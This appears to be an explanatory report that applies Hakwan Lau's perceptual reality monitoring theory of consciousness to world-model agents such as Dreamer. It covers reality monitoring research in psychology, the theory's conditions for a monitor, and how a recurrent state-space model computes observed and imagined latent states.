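# Imagination and perception in world-model agents under perceptual reality monitoring theory

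## What world-model agents do and what reality monitoring is

A world-model agent is a program that learns to predict how its actions will change its surroundings. It can use these predictions to practise on events that never happened or to compare courses of action before taking one. Engineers call this imagination, without implying that the agent experiences anything. In psychology, reality monitoring refers to the processes by which people tell what they perceived from what they imagined. Some neuroscientists and philosophers now also use these processes to explain consciousness. According to perceptual reality monitoring theory, which the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed, a perceptual state becomes conscious when a mechanism in the brain classes it as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment, rather than as noise or imagination.

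World-model agents have both perceptual and imaginative states, and they keep the two apart somehow. Whether how they do this matters to the theory depends on details of both the agents and the theory, and describing those details requires some vocabulary.

### Learning to fetch a cup

Suppose a robot arm with a single camera has to pick a cup off a slow conveyor belt. Halfway along, the belt carries the cup behind a box, which hides it from the camera for about two seconds. The cup then comes out on the far side, unless the belt has stopped or someone has taken the cup.

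In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent gets better at such a task by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation (here, a camera image) and takes an action (a small movement of the arm or gripper). It also receives a numerical reward, say 1 when the gripper closes on the cup and 0 otherwise. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out the standard formalism, the Markov decision process. The environment is in a state s_t, the agent draws an action a_t from its policy π(a_t | s_t), and the environment moves to a new state with probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). The goal is to learn the policy with the highest expected total reward.

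Reward often comes late. The robot earns nothing until it has the cup, so most of its movements produce no immediate sign of being good or bad. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a given state, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … | s_t = s ]

An arm held open above the spot where the cup will emerge has received no reward yet, but its state has a high value. In the agents most relevant to this report, an actor network holds the policy and a critic network estimates value.

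A single image does not determine the state of the world. Once the cup is hidden behind the box, the camera produces the same image whether the cup is still there or gone. An agent that reacted only to the current image would have no reason to move its arm to the far side, so it has to retain information from earlier images.

### Running the model without the camera

Learning by trial and error on real equipment also takes many trials, which Oh notes can be slow, costly or unsafe for robots and self-driving cars. One remedy is a world model, a learned network that predicts how the agent's situation changes with its actions. The agent can query it as often as needed without moving the arm.

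Most current world models predict latent states rather than images. A latent state is a compact set of numbers that forms the agent's internal description of its situation. When the camera is running, an encoder network computes an observed state from the current image and, in many designs, a running memory of what came before. Without the camera, a dynamics network computes an imagined state by predicting the next latent state from only the memory and the last action.

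A rollout is a chain of imagined states and actions. In the general recipe that Oh gives, the agent encodes one real image to get a starting point. The policy then picks an action, the model updates its memory, and the dynamics network supplies a probability distribution over next latent states, from which the program draws one. The policy picks an action for that state, and so on for as many steps as the designer wants. Since each draw is random, two rollouts from the same start can part ways: in one the cup comes out from behind the box on time, in another the belt has stopped. (Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment, a useful habit.)

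Only the first state comes from a real image, but the policy receives every state as a vector in the same format, and the same networks process them all. Training also pushes the model's predictions to agree with what the encoder computes when the real image arrives, so imagined states differ less from observed ones as the model improves.

The terms "observed" and "imagined" describe how the agent computed a latent state. If the camera is running while the cup is behind the box, the agent's state is observed because the agent computed it with current sensor input. However, whatever that state encodes about the cup comes from memory and prediction, so an observed state can still be largely guesswork about a particular object.

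Only explicit world models produce rollouts of the kind just described. Oh distinguishes these models, which have a transition function that one can run forward, from implicit ones, whose predictive knowledge is spread through a network's representations with no separate simulator to query.

Some agents run their rollouts offline, for training. Between attempts at the belt, the program takes stored moments from past attempts, imagines thousands of reaches from each, and adjusts the actor and critic on the results. When the arm next moves, the actor responds to the current observed state without imagining anything. An early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained its controller on imagined rollouts, as does Dreamer, the line of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Other agents imagine at decision time. With the cup out of sight, such a program would roll out a few dozen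 candidate movements, score them, carry out the first step of the best one, and start again with the next image. Textbooks tend to use one word for both. *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of McGill University course slides that follows the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses "planning" for any use of a model to improve a value function or policy.

The timing of imagination matters a good deal for reality monitoring. An agent that imagines while it acts can represent an imagined cup and a real one within the same fraction of a second, so it needs some way to keep its arm from reaching for the imagined one. This problem doesn't arise if the agent imagines only between attempts, because the two cups never compete for control of the arm.

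### From remembered events to present ones

According to the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the concept of reality monitoring in 1981 to explain how people distinguish memories of thoughts and imaginings from memories of perceived events, and why they sometimes confuse them. The concept followed a series of experiments on how much people add to what they hear. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson recalled one she did with John Bransford. Participants heard a story in which a spy throws a secret document into a fireplace, and many later "recognised" a sentence saying that the spy burned it, which they had not heard. Johnson wondered what keeps the mind from fabricating everything if it fills gaps so freely.

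Her answer, which grew into a broader account known as the source monitoring framework, is that people infer a memory's origin from its characteristics, because memories carry no label stating where they came from. Memories of perceived events tend to hold more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to hold more traces of the mental work that produced them. This inference can go wrong in predictable ways. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

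The usual laboratory test has a study phase and a later memory test. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 volunteers familiar word pairs. Some were complete ("Laurel and Hardy"), and others left the volunteer to supply the second word ("Laurel and …"). Later, the volunteers saw or heard the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never encountered the pair. They judged the source less accurately when they heard the words through headphones than when they read them on a screen, which fits the framework, since inner speech resembles a heard voice more than it resembles print. They also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

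*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a version of this task to six language models. For each word pair, the models either received both words or generated the second one themselves, and then had to judge which had happened. This is close to the 1981 sense of reality monitoring, but it concerns the origin of a word in a text. A robot trying to catch a cup has to identify the origin of its present state correctly while it is acting.

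Later work extended reality monitoring to present experience. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) distinguishes deciding after the fact whether an event really happened from deciding in the moment whether a sensory experience reflects perception or imagination. The paper uses "imagination" for any sensory experience that arises without the corresponding external signal, including dreams and hallucinations. People can mistake imagination for perception, and they can also mistake perception for imagination. The second, less familiar error is called the Perky effect, after Mary Cheves West Perky, who reported in 1910 that people picturing an object can fail to notice a faint real image of the same object. The table shows the four combinations from the 2022 paper, with a robot counterpart added for illustration.

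| True source | Attributed source | In people | In the cup robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | Ordinary perception | The arm closes on a cup in view |
| External | Internal | Perky effect | The cup comes out from behind the box and the arm ignores it |
| Internal | External | Hallucination, dreaming | The arm closes on empty air where a rollout placed the cup |
| Internal | Internal | Mental imagery, working memory | The program compares imagined reaches while the arm waits |

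The robot column should be read with caution, because an arm that closes on empty air may have mistaken an imagined cup for a real one or may only have misjudged the speed of the belt. Source and reliability are different properties. A state's source is whether current input caused it or the system generated it internally, and its reliability is how likely it is to be accurate, whatever its source. For example, a view of the cup through a dirty lens has an external source but is unreliable, while an internal prediction of where a steady belt will have carried the cup in half a second may be very reliable.

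The brain has to distinguish imagination from perception because it seems to use the same system for both. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) consider the alternatives, using the example of someone who wonders whether a new couch will fit through the front door. A brain with a complete second copy of its perceptual system could imagine this without any risk of confusion, but the copy would have to duplicate everything perception had learned about how objects look and move. Copying only the representation of the couch would require less duplication but would not work. They compare it to a photograph of a video game, which shows the current state of the game but does not contain the rules that determine what happens next. The remaining option is to imagine with the perceptual system itself, and considerable evidence from brain imaging, along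 with some from single-cell recordings, suggests that people do this. As a result, activity in the system does not by itself show whether there is a couch in the doorway.

World-model agents resemble the third option more than the first. Learning separate models for interpreting camera input and for imagining would waste data, so designers mostly have the agent learn one model for both.

### What "conscious" means here

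The theory makes a claim about consciousness, a word with several meanings. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, uses the word in the sense that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard: a system has a conscious experience when there is "something it is like" for the system to have it. The report then relies on examples rather than further definitions. Seeing a page, hearing birdsong and feeling an itch are conscious. Hormone regulation is not, and neither is the processing of an image that another image follows too quickly for the viewer to see the first, although the unseen image can still speed up a later response. The report distinguishes this sense from "access consciousness", the philosopher Ned Block's term for a state's being available for reasoning and the control of action. A latent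 state that steers a robot arm might partly meet the definition of access consciousness without being a conscious experience in Nagel's sense.

Their list of conscious experiences also includes visualising a loved one's face. This is awkward for any theory on which consciousness depends on something being judged real, because the theory must also explain why imagining feels like anything.

Perceptual reality monitoring theory is a higher-order theory. A first-order representation is about the world, for example that the cup is ten centimetres to the left of the box. A higher-order representation is about another representation, for example that this estimate of the cup's position is good and currently comes from the camera. Higher-order theories hold that first-order representations alone are not enough for experience. According to Dijkstra, Morales and Peters, the leading versions all include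 some reality-monitoring signal that evaluates first-order visual content, but differ on what that signal is. Lau's version posits a dedicated signal, while a rival, the higher-order state space account, takes the vividness of the representation as the main cue.

All of this comes from research on brains, so applying it to a robot requires a further assumption, computational functionalism. This is the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever material performs it. Butlin and colleagues adopt it as a working hypothesis for what they call pragmatic reasons. If it is true, a theory of which computations matter in people also applies to machines. Many people reject it. Butlin and colleagues cite John Searle, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch among the opponents, and note that consciousness may need some feature of living organisms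 that no computation supplies. In that case, an agent could satisfy every condition of the theory without being conscious. This report assumes functionalism despite that risk. Confidence that an agent is conscious because it meets the theory's conditions should therefore be no higher than confidence that the theory and functionalism are both true.

This kind of functionalism ties consciousness to a system's algorithm rather than to its inputs and outputs. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so a robot that never grabs at an imaginary cup has not thereby shown that it monitors reality. Its designers may have built it so that it never has to tell imagined states from observed ones. In most world-model agents, a fixed program called the schedule determines when to compute observed states and when to compute imagined ones, and it sends each to its proper use.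 If Johnson was right that the mind has to work out where its contents came from, people have no such program to rely on.

Nobody appears to have published an assessment of Dreamer using the theory, so any assessment requires applying the theory's published conditions to how the agents work. The questions are whether the agents' separation of imagined from observed states amounts to reality monitoring and, if not, what would have to change in the agents before it did.

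## What the theory requires of a reality monitor

Activity in the brain's sensory areas has internal causes other than imagination. Michel gives three in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* as part of his case for the theory. Neurons fire at random, and the random firing of face-selective neurons can be as strong as their response to an actual face. Visual areas also carry information about things that are no longer in view. After someone memorises the identities and positions of five objects, researchers can still decode both from activity in those areas when the objects have been out of sight for ten seconds. When people expect a stimulus, the neurons that represent it can become active before it appears.

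A person in any of these situations should not conclude that the thing is there now. Michel infers that the brain needs a mechanism, the monitor, that lets similar signals have different effects on belief. Proponents of the theory often call it a "discriminator", after the part of a generative adversarial network that inspired them. "Monitor" is the safer word, because a machine-learning discriminator only sorts samples into real and generated, and the theory requires much more than that.

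### Judging a signal from the inside

Some signals never reach the monitor, either because they are too weak or too brief or because they come from cells with no direct connection to it, such as retinal ganglion cells. Each signal that does reach it is caused by something in the outside world, by a top-down process such as memory or expectation, or by noise. Michel classes both top-down activity and noise as internally generated.

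The monitor has no independent view of the world against which to check a signal. It has to infer the cause from the signal's properties, much as people, on Johnson's account, infer where a memory came from. Michel thinks that the most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far current activity departs from the average level of noise. A simple way to write this is

z = (x − m) / s

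where x is the strength of the current signal, m is the average strength of the noise, and s is how much the noise varies. The monitor might accept a signal whenever z is above 2, say. It probably can't track m and s exactly across the whole perceptual system, so Michel suggests that it relies on assumptions about them.

Wrong assumptions would produce characteristic errors. Suppose the monitor assumes m = 10 and s = 2 (invented numbers) and so accepts anything stronger than 14. If the neurons become more excitable and noise alone reaches 15, the monitor will accept noise. Michel reports that people make more false alarms when their sensory neurons are more excitable just before a stimulus. They also give higher confidence and visibility ratings, even when they are no more accurate.

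Now suppose that damage to the primary visual cortex weakens all activity, so that the noise averages 4 with s = 1 and a real stimulus produces a signal of 8. The stimulus stands out clearly from the actual noise (z = 4), but a monitor that still uses the old values computes z = −1 and classifies the signal as noise. This is how the theory explains blindsight, in which patients with such damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

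A monitor whose assumptions can be wrong in either direction fits both findings rather easily, so the explanation would be stronger if someone could measure those assumptions separately. Not everyone accepts the standard reading of blindsight either. In a review of Lau's 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, published under the same title, Phillips and Brown suggest that the evidence may not rule out weak experiences that patients are reluctant to report.

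Another cue is voluntary control. A signal that changes with a person's intentions is more likely to be self-generated. For example, people can turn an imagined cup blue by deciding to, but they can't do this to a real one. Control is not enough on its own, however, because people also change what they see by moving their eyes. Michel's remaining cue is predictability. Internal signals that arise involuntarily are usually less predictable than signals with an external cause.

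These cues can also count against a real stimulus. Researchers can use contact lenses with a tiny projector attached to hold an image at one point on the retina however the eye moves. The image then follows the person's gaze, which objects in the world don't normally do, and in most cases it fades from view. Michel interprets this as the monitor rejecting a signal because it behaves like an internal one, even though the light is real.

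### A pointer and a verdict

The monitor has to pass on its assessment in a form that other systems can use. Michel hypothesizes that it does this with a pointer, which in computer science is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. A program can follow the pointer to get the information. If a representation of a red dot is stored at address 101, the monitor's output combines a pointer to 101 with a verdict, without describing the dot itself. Michel puts this output into words as "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated".

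The tag that the monitor outputs is the theory's higher-order representation. Lau and Michel think the monitor is in the prefrontal cortex. If that region holds pointers rather than copies, researchers should be able to decode from it whether someone is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily which stimulus it is. Michel cites recordings in which activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex differed between items in view and items in working memory. These recordings show that the region carries information about this difference, but not that the brain uses it to decide what to believe. Michel calls the evidence for pointers themselves preliminary.

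The tag goes to a general system for forming beliefs. When that system follows a pointer with a positive verdict, the person becomes strongly disposed to believe that they are seeing a red dot. This disposition persists even if the person is told that there is no dot. Butlin and colleagues cite the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who knows about the illusion. They call this feature of experience its "assertoric force".

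According to Michel, a state without a pointer is unconscious even if it affects behaviour. Proponents cite an experiment by Lau and Passingham, which Butlin and colleagues describe, as support for a separate process of this kind. Participants had to identify a shape that the researchers masked in different ways. They did equally well in two of the masking conditions, but in one of them they were more likely to say that they had seen the shape rather than guessed. If their reports were accurate, their awareness differed between the two conditions even though their performance was the same.

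The account is less settled on imagery. Read literally, Michel's formulation makes a state conscious when the monitor sends a pointer to it, and the tag "101 is internally generated" contains a pointer. A person who visualises a friend's face would then be conscious of the face and also disposed to treat it as imaginary. Butlin and colleagues, by contrast, say that perceptual states become conscious when the monitor identifies them as reliable, which seems to exclude imagery. They mention two ways imagery could still be conscious. The monitor may put it in a separate class with its own kind of experience, or imagery may carry a small amount of assertoric force, which would fit some experiments on how people confuse imagery with perception. The choice matters for machines because, on the first option, a state that a machine correctly tagged as imagined could still be conscious.

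### Four conditions for a machine

To assess a machine, we need to know which features of the brain mechanism described in Michel's chapter are essential. Michel and Lau are more explicit about this in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, a short reply to critics. They say the mechanism must distinguish internally generated sensory activity from externally triggered activity, and meaningful signals from noise. "Most importantly", it must send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. Together with Michel's points about shared sensory neurons and pointers, these requirements give four conditions.

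| Condition | Basis in the theory | Closest indicator | A cup robot that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception and internal generation share one medium | The same neurons carry signals with different causes | HOT-1 | It simulates reaches in a separate program, in a format that its vision system never uses |
| 2. A mechanism assesses the source and reliability of states in that medium | The monitor's cues | HOT-2 | It passes on every estimate of the cup's position without checking any of them |
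| 3. The mechanism's output is about those states | The pointer | HOT-2, in part | It raises a general alarm in poor light, which it does not link to any estimate |
| 4. A general belief and action system is strongly disposed to follow the output | The stubborn disposition to believe | HOT-3 | It writes its verdicts to a log file while the arm moves regardless |

The indicators come from a checklist that Butlin and colleagues drew up from several theories of consciousness. "HOT" stands for higher-order theory. Because Michel was a coauthor, the close match between the indicators and his chapter does not independently confirm the theory.

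HOT-1 requires "generative, top-down or noisy perception modules". The reasoning is that a monitor is useful only if activity in the perceptual system can have more than one cause. Because of the "or", a camera system with random sensor noise and no imagination would meet HOT-1, so the shared-medium condition is stricter. HOT-2 requires metacognitive monitoring (monitoring of the system's own states) that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. HOT-3 requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, and a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with the monitoring. An image classifier that never acts would therefore not meet HOT-3, however well it monitored its own states.

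The last two conditions are connected. Butlin and colleagues note that a monitor's output means "real" partly because the system as a whole tends to treat states with that label as real. Suppose a number inside the cup robot is high whenever the camera is on and low whenever it is off. If nothing in the robot uses the number, it correlates with perception and an engineer could read it, but it isn't yet a tag.

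A further indicator, HOT-4, concerns how experiences feel rather than whether they occur. It requires sparse and smooth coding that places similar qualities, such as red and orange, close together in a "quality space". Butlin and colleagues think AI systems could meet this requirement fairly easily. Their follow-up paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), still derives indicators from neuroscientific theories and uses them to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious. It also explicitly allows for indicators from future theories.

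### Reliable, or real?

The theory's proponents describe the monitor's task both as judging reliability and as identifying a signal's source, which are not equivalent. In Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory*, Lau says that conscious perception requires a higher-order representation of a perceptual state as "a reliable reflection of the external world right now". HOT-2 also concerns reliability. Michel, however, says that the monitor's main function is to stop internally generated signals from having the effects that externally caused ones should have. One of his two sample verdicts, "reflects the world as it is right now", describes accuracy, while the other, "is internally generated", describes origin.

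Michel and Lau treat these as two separate tasks for the same circuit. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) also describes the theory's higher-order representation as having two dimensions, one for the strength of a signal and one for whether it comes from reality or imagination. The paper describes the representation in the rival higher-order state space account as having only the strength dimension.

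A machine could easily do one task without the other. The table compares two simple monitors for the cup robot. One accepts a state if and only if its source is external, and the other if and only if the state is likely to be accurate.

| State | Source-only monitor | Reliability-only monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A clear view of the cup | Accepts | Accepts |
| A blurred view through a dirty lens | Accepts | Rejects |
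| An estimate of where the steady belt has carried the hidden cup by now | Rejects | Accepts |
| An imagined scene in which someone has swapped the cup for a bowl | Rejects | Rejects |

Engineers could build the source-only monitor from a single bit that records whether the camera supplied the state. For the reliability-only monitor, they could train a network to predict its own errors.

The hidden cup is the hard case for the theory. Michel says people should not believe there is a dog in front of them if they merely expect to see one. By that standard, the monitor should not class the estimate of the cup's position as perception. By Lau's definition it arguably should, since the estimate reliably reflects the world at that moment. The robot also has good reason to act on the estimate, so that it is in position when the cup comes out.

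A reality monitor must also judge whether a state is reliable about the present. A rollout might predict very accurately where the cup will be in two seconds if the arm stays still, but an arm that closed on that position immediately would miss. Lau's phrase "right now" excludes such a state, whereas a monitor that scored predictions only for accuracy would accept it.

The two descriptions can be reconciled if "noise" means any activity that a current stimulus did not cause. Butlin and colleagues support this reading when they introduce the theory, since they list expectation, imagination, dreaming, memory and random noise among the kinds of activity that the monitor has to tell apart. But someone who applied HOT-2 literally could pass a system that only estimated the noise in its sensors. To avoid this, an assessment has to check separately whether the system monitors the source of its activity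 and whether it monitors reliability.

### A robot with an urge to believe in red

Lau and Michel have both described what a machine that met the conditions might be like. In Michel's version, a robot has colour sensors, a monitor and a general, rational system for forming beliefs. Noise sometimes activates the sensors. When the monitor tags activity in the red sensor as reflecting the world, the robot becomes strongly disposed to believe that something red is in front of it. If it has other evidence that nothing red is there, it might report that it knows this but still feels an urge to believe otherwise. If an engineer prevents the monitor from detecting some signals, the robot forms no perceptual beliefs about what they represent.

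Michel then supposes that the red and blue sensors respond so similarly that the monitor's pointers lead to the same address for both. The robot would then form the same belief whichever colour is present, and it could say that people call the surfaces "red" and "blue" but they are the same to it. Its judgments about colour depend on how its own sensors respond, and Michel thinks this goes some way towards giving it a subjective perspective. He concludes that such a robot is "as good as any other guess" about what a conscious artificial system would look like.

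The robot's belief system must be able to reason from any evidence, but it must not be able to reason the urge away. A well-designed estimator might have no such urge, because it could give a faulty sensor less weight as soon as it had evidence of the fault. An engineer might therefore consider it a defect for the robot to be persistently drawn towards a belief it already has grounds to reject.

Michel and Lau wrote in 2021 that current AI systems, whether they ran on large or small networks, had not met the theory's requirements. Butlin and colleagues report that Lau's book makes the same claim. The claim rested partly on AI systems' lack of general reasoning capacities, and this part is the most dated because it predates the language models now in wide use. But a system that reasons well in text might still have no perceptual states to monitor, so progress in reasoning alone does not show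 that the requirements have been met. Lau has sometimes made the gap sound smaller. Schwitzgebel (2026) reports in *AI and Consciousness* that Lau coauthored a 2017 article arguing that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

### How simple could a conscious machine be?

If the conditions are easy to meet, the theory may imply consciousness in systems that almost nobody thinks are conscious. Michel and Lau were replying to a version of this worry, which Doerig and colleagues posed as a dilemma for higher-order theories. If a "higher-order thought" is a thought in the everyday sense, it is unclear how such a theory could apply to anything unlike a person. If it is any computation in which one stage processes the output of another, a network of a few nodes could be conscious.

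Michel and Lau answer that a handful of nodes could not do what their theory requires. They say that separating internal from external activity is computationally demanding, and that the result has to feed into a general system for belief and rational decision. Butlin and colleagues explain that a general system can in principle draw on any belief when it examines another belief or reasons about what to do. The cup robot would need to be able to combine "the cup is beside the box" with "the technician says the belt is broken" and use the result for purposes other than reaching. A network that only turns camera images into arm movements has no such system.

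This answer excludes the tiny network but leaves open how much generality is enough. It is unclear, for example, whether a program with a few dozen beliefs and simple rules for combining them would qualify. According to Phillips and Brown, Lau accepts that relatively simple robots could be conscious if they had the right monitor, though he thinks most simple robots are not. He also objects that rival global theories, on which a state is conscious when it is widely available to other systems, would make very simple programs and robots conscious. The difference between the simple robots that he thinks could be conscious and the ones he cites against global theories depends on how the monitor and the belief system work, but Phillips and Brown find that he gives little computational detail about the monitor.

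A related objection is that many machines already compute how confident they are, with no sign of experience. A classifier that gives an 80% probability that an image shows a cat is easy to dismiss, because its output is about the image, so it has no higher-order representation. A Kalman filter, the algorithm that many drones and navigation systems use to track their position, is harder to dismiss. It predicts the vehicle's position from a model of its motion and then corrects the prediction with a measurement, writing both results to the same set of numbers. It also keeps a running estimate of how far wrong those numbers are likely to be. Perception and prediction therefore share a medium, and the error estimate refers to the states in that medium and assesses their reliability.

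The filter still falls short in two respects. It doesn't work out whether a state came from prediction or measurement, because the program fixes the order of the two steps. It also has no general belief system, only a controller that uses the position to steer. Adding a label for source would be trivial, so the theory again relies mainly on the requirement for general belief to avoid implausible implications. The higher-order state space account can't rule out the filter for failing to judge source, because that account has only a single dimension of strength.

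More elaborate self-assessment would not automatically qualify as reality monitoring either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that if AI systems can audit their internal states to explain their own workings, their designers are in effect building a higher-order thought mechanism. That may be right for higher-order theories in general, but Lau's version would require the audit to cover perceptual states and its results to determine which of those states the system believes.

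### Lau's challenge and what it leaves open

Lau expects some readers to find it hard to accept that a robot like Michel's has experiences. In a passage from his book that Michel quotes, Lau asks them to name a more plausible candidate. He mentions three alternatives without endorsing them: an inactive set of logic gates, a piece of brain tissue in a dish, and a simple network that can broadcast information globally.

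The challenge has some force against other functionalist theories, which have to attribute consciousness to some machine or other. It has less force against someone who doubts that any machine is conscious, because even the best candidate on a list may not be conscious. The list is also selective. Phillips and Brown think that Lau neglects theories that start from biology and tie consciousness to the way an organism combines sensory information with its bodily needs. Someone who held such a view could name an animal, rather than a machine, as the better candidate. Phillips and Brown also ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex cope, since their senses are presumably as noisy as people's. If another mechanism filters the noise for them, a defender of the theory needs to say whether that mechanism would produce consciousness too.

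Michel and Lau are more guarded about machines than the challenge suggests. They accept that an artificial system could be conscious in principle, but do not insist on it. Building a monitor that works in real time, along with a suitable sensory system and general reasoning, might require hardware so much like a nervous system that it would in effect be biological. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, which cites Lau's book among its sources, says that conventional systems seem able to implement gating mechanisms that select information for further processing. The two positions are compatible, since a simple gate is much less than the full system Michel and Lau describe.

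A deeper doubt is whether any monitor would be enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains that critics of higher-order theories ask whether the higher-order state must itself be conscious. If so, it needs a further state to represent it, and so on without end. If not, it seems odd that an unconscious state could make another one conscious. Lau's theory can avoid the regress, because the monitor works automatically and nothing requires its tags to be conscious. On this view, being conscious consists in having the right tag and the right effects on belief, so the monitor doesn't need to be conscious itself. That still doesn't explain why a tagged state should feel like anything. Phillips and Brown note that a "zombie" with a monitor but no experience is easy to conceive of, and that Lau does not claim to have solved this problem. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete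 Translation*, describes a similar pressure on higher-order theorists to say whether prefrontal activity suffices for experience or merely allows people to report it.

A monitor may also be unnecessary for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues give the usual argument for higher-order theories, which is that people are aware of their conscious states and that being aware of something involves representing it. Schwitzgebel calls a version of the first premise luminosity and lists it among ten features that might be essential to consciousness. He argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can show which of the ten are essential. If conscious states do not require this awareness, a machine could be conscious without a monitor, and failing the four conditions would show only that it was not conscious in the way the theory describes.

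Someone who accepts the theory still has to decide what the monitor tags. Phillips and Brown point out that Lau leaves this open, and that it could be the activity of single neurons, a larger population, or an entire level of the visual system. They also ask whether one decision sorts activity into noise, perception, memory and imagination, or whether several related processes do so for different purposes. In *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, Peters reads a proposal by Stephen Fleming and Michel as a winner-take-all policy, in which the monitor slowly settles on one first-order representation to tag as real. She argues that other policies could be at work without being noticed.

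For an artificial agent, these are design decisions. The cup robot's latent state may encode the visible box, the cup hidden behind it and the moving belt in one set of numbers. If the robot can attach only one tag to the whole set, it must label either its guess about the cup as perception or its view of the box as imagination.

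## How a Dreamer agent computes observed and imagined states

The first three versions of Dreamer use a kind of world model called a recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, along with PlaNet, an agent that learned to control simulated bodies from camera images. They suggest thinking of it as a non-linear version of the Kalman filter described above. Unlike that filter, the model must learn from data both what its state should contain and how that state changes.

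### Memory and sample

The latent state at time t has two parts, h_t and z_t. The first is the recurrent state, which serves as the agent's memory:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The network f computes the memory h_t from the previous memory, the previous z and the last action. h_t holds only what the agent could know before seeing the current image, because f does not take that image as input. In the cup robot, h_t might encode that the cup went behind the box a second ago and that the gripper has since moved to the right.

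The second part, z_t, is where observed and imagined states differ. For an observed state, the program draws z_t from the encoder's distribution, which depends on the memory and the current image x_t:

observed: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

For an imagined state, the distribution comes from the dynamics network, here called the dynamics predictor, and depends on the memory alone:

imagined: z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t)

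Papers on Dreamer call q the posterior and p the prior. Oh presents the same equations as the general recipe for explicit world models, which means that much of what follows also applies to other models of this kind.

The two distributions have the same form, and so do their samples. In DreamerV3, z_t is a list of categorical variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3 and three related agents, lists 32 variables with 32 classes each for its version of DreamerV3, so z_t can take about 10^48 different values. Training determines what the variables represent, and none is reserved for recording whether an image was available.

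If the camera cuts out at time t, the memory h_t is unaffected, and only z_t has to come from a different network. At t+1, however, f computes the memory from the imagined z_t, so from then on both parts of the state depend on prediction.

Hafner and colleagues designed PlaNet so that all information from an image must pass through the sampling of z_t. Otherwise, the model could have learned to reconstruct an image by passing it straight through. The camera therefore affects the state only through z_t, and during a rollout the model uses its prediction for z_t instead.

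Three more networks, called heads, read the complete state:

reward: r_t ~ p(r_t | h_t, z_t)

continuation: c_t ~ p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

decoder: x_t ~ p(x_t | h_t, z_t)

The reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts whether the attempt goes on (c_t = 1) or has ended (c_t = 0). The decoder turns observed and imagined states back into images, so researchers can see what a rollout contains. In one demonstration, DreamerV3 received five images of a maze and a list of actions, and the decoder produced 45 more frames from imagined states.

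PlaNet needed both the deterministic and the random part of its state. Hafner and colleagues compared the full model with one that had only a deterministic memory and one that had only random samples, on six simulated control tasks. The version without random samples did not learn. A deterministic model can represent only one future, and the planner can exploit errors in that future. The version without a deterministic memory did worse than the full model because information tends to get lost when it passes through a random draw at every step. In one task, which involved balancing a pole on a cart, the cart could leave the camera's view, much like the cup behind the box.

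### Pulling prediction and perception together

The encoder and the dynamics predictor are different networks, so nothing guarantees at the outset that their outputs will resemble each other. Training has to bring this about. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, train DreamerV3's world model on recorded experience by reducing the expected value of a single loss, summed over the time steps of each sequence:

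L = 1 · L_pred + 1 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −log p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − log p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − log p(c_t | h_t, z_t)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z_t | h_t, x_t)) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ sg(p(z_t | h_t)) ])

The prediction loss L_pred is low when the heads can recover the image, the reward and the continuation flag from an observed state. It keeps the encoder from discarding what the image shows. In an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the image part of this loss and much less on predicting reward.

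The other two terms contain the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. Here it compares the distribution the agent computes using the image to the one it computes without it, so it is large when the image shows something the agent did not predict from its memory.

Both terms contain the same divergence, but they change different networks. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that whatever is inside the brackets is treated as fixed during training. In L_dyn the encoder's output is fixed, so training changes the prediction to match perception. In L_rep the prediction is fixed, so training changes the encoder to produce states that are easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, but it still favours ways of encoding images that the agent could have anticipated, so an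 observed state is not a neutral record of the image.

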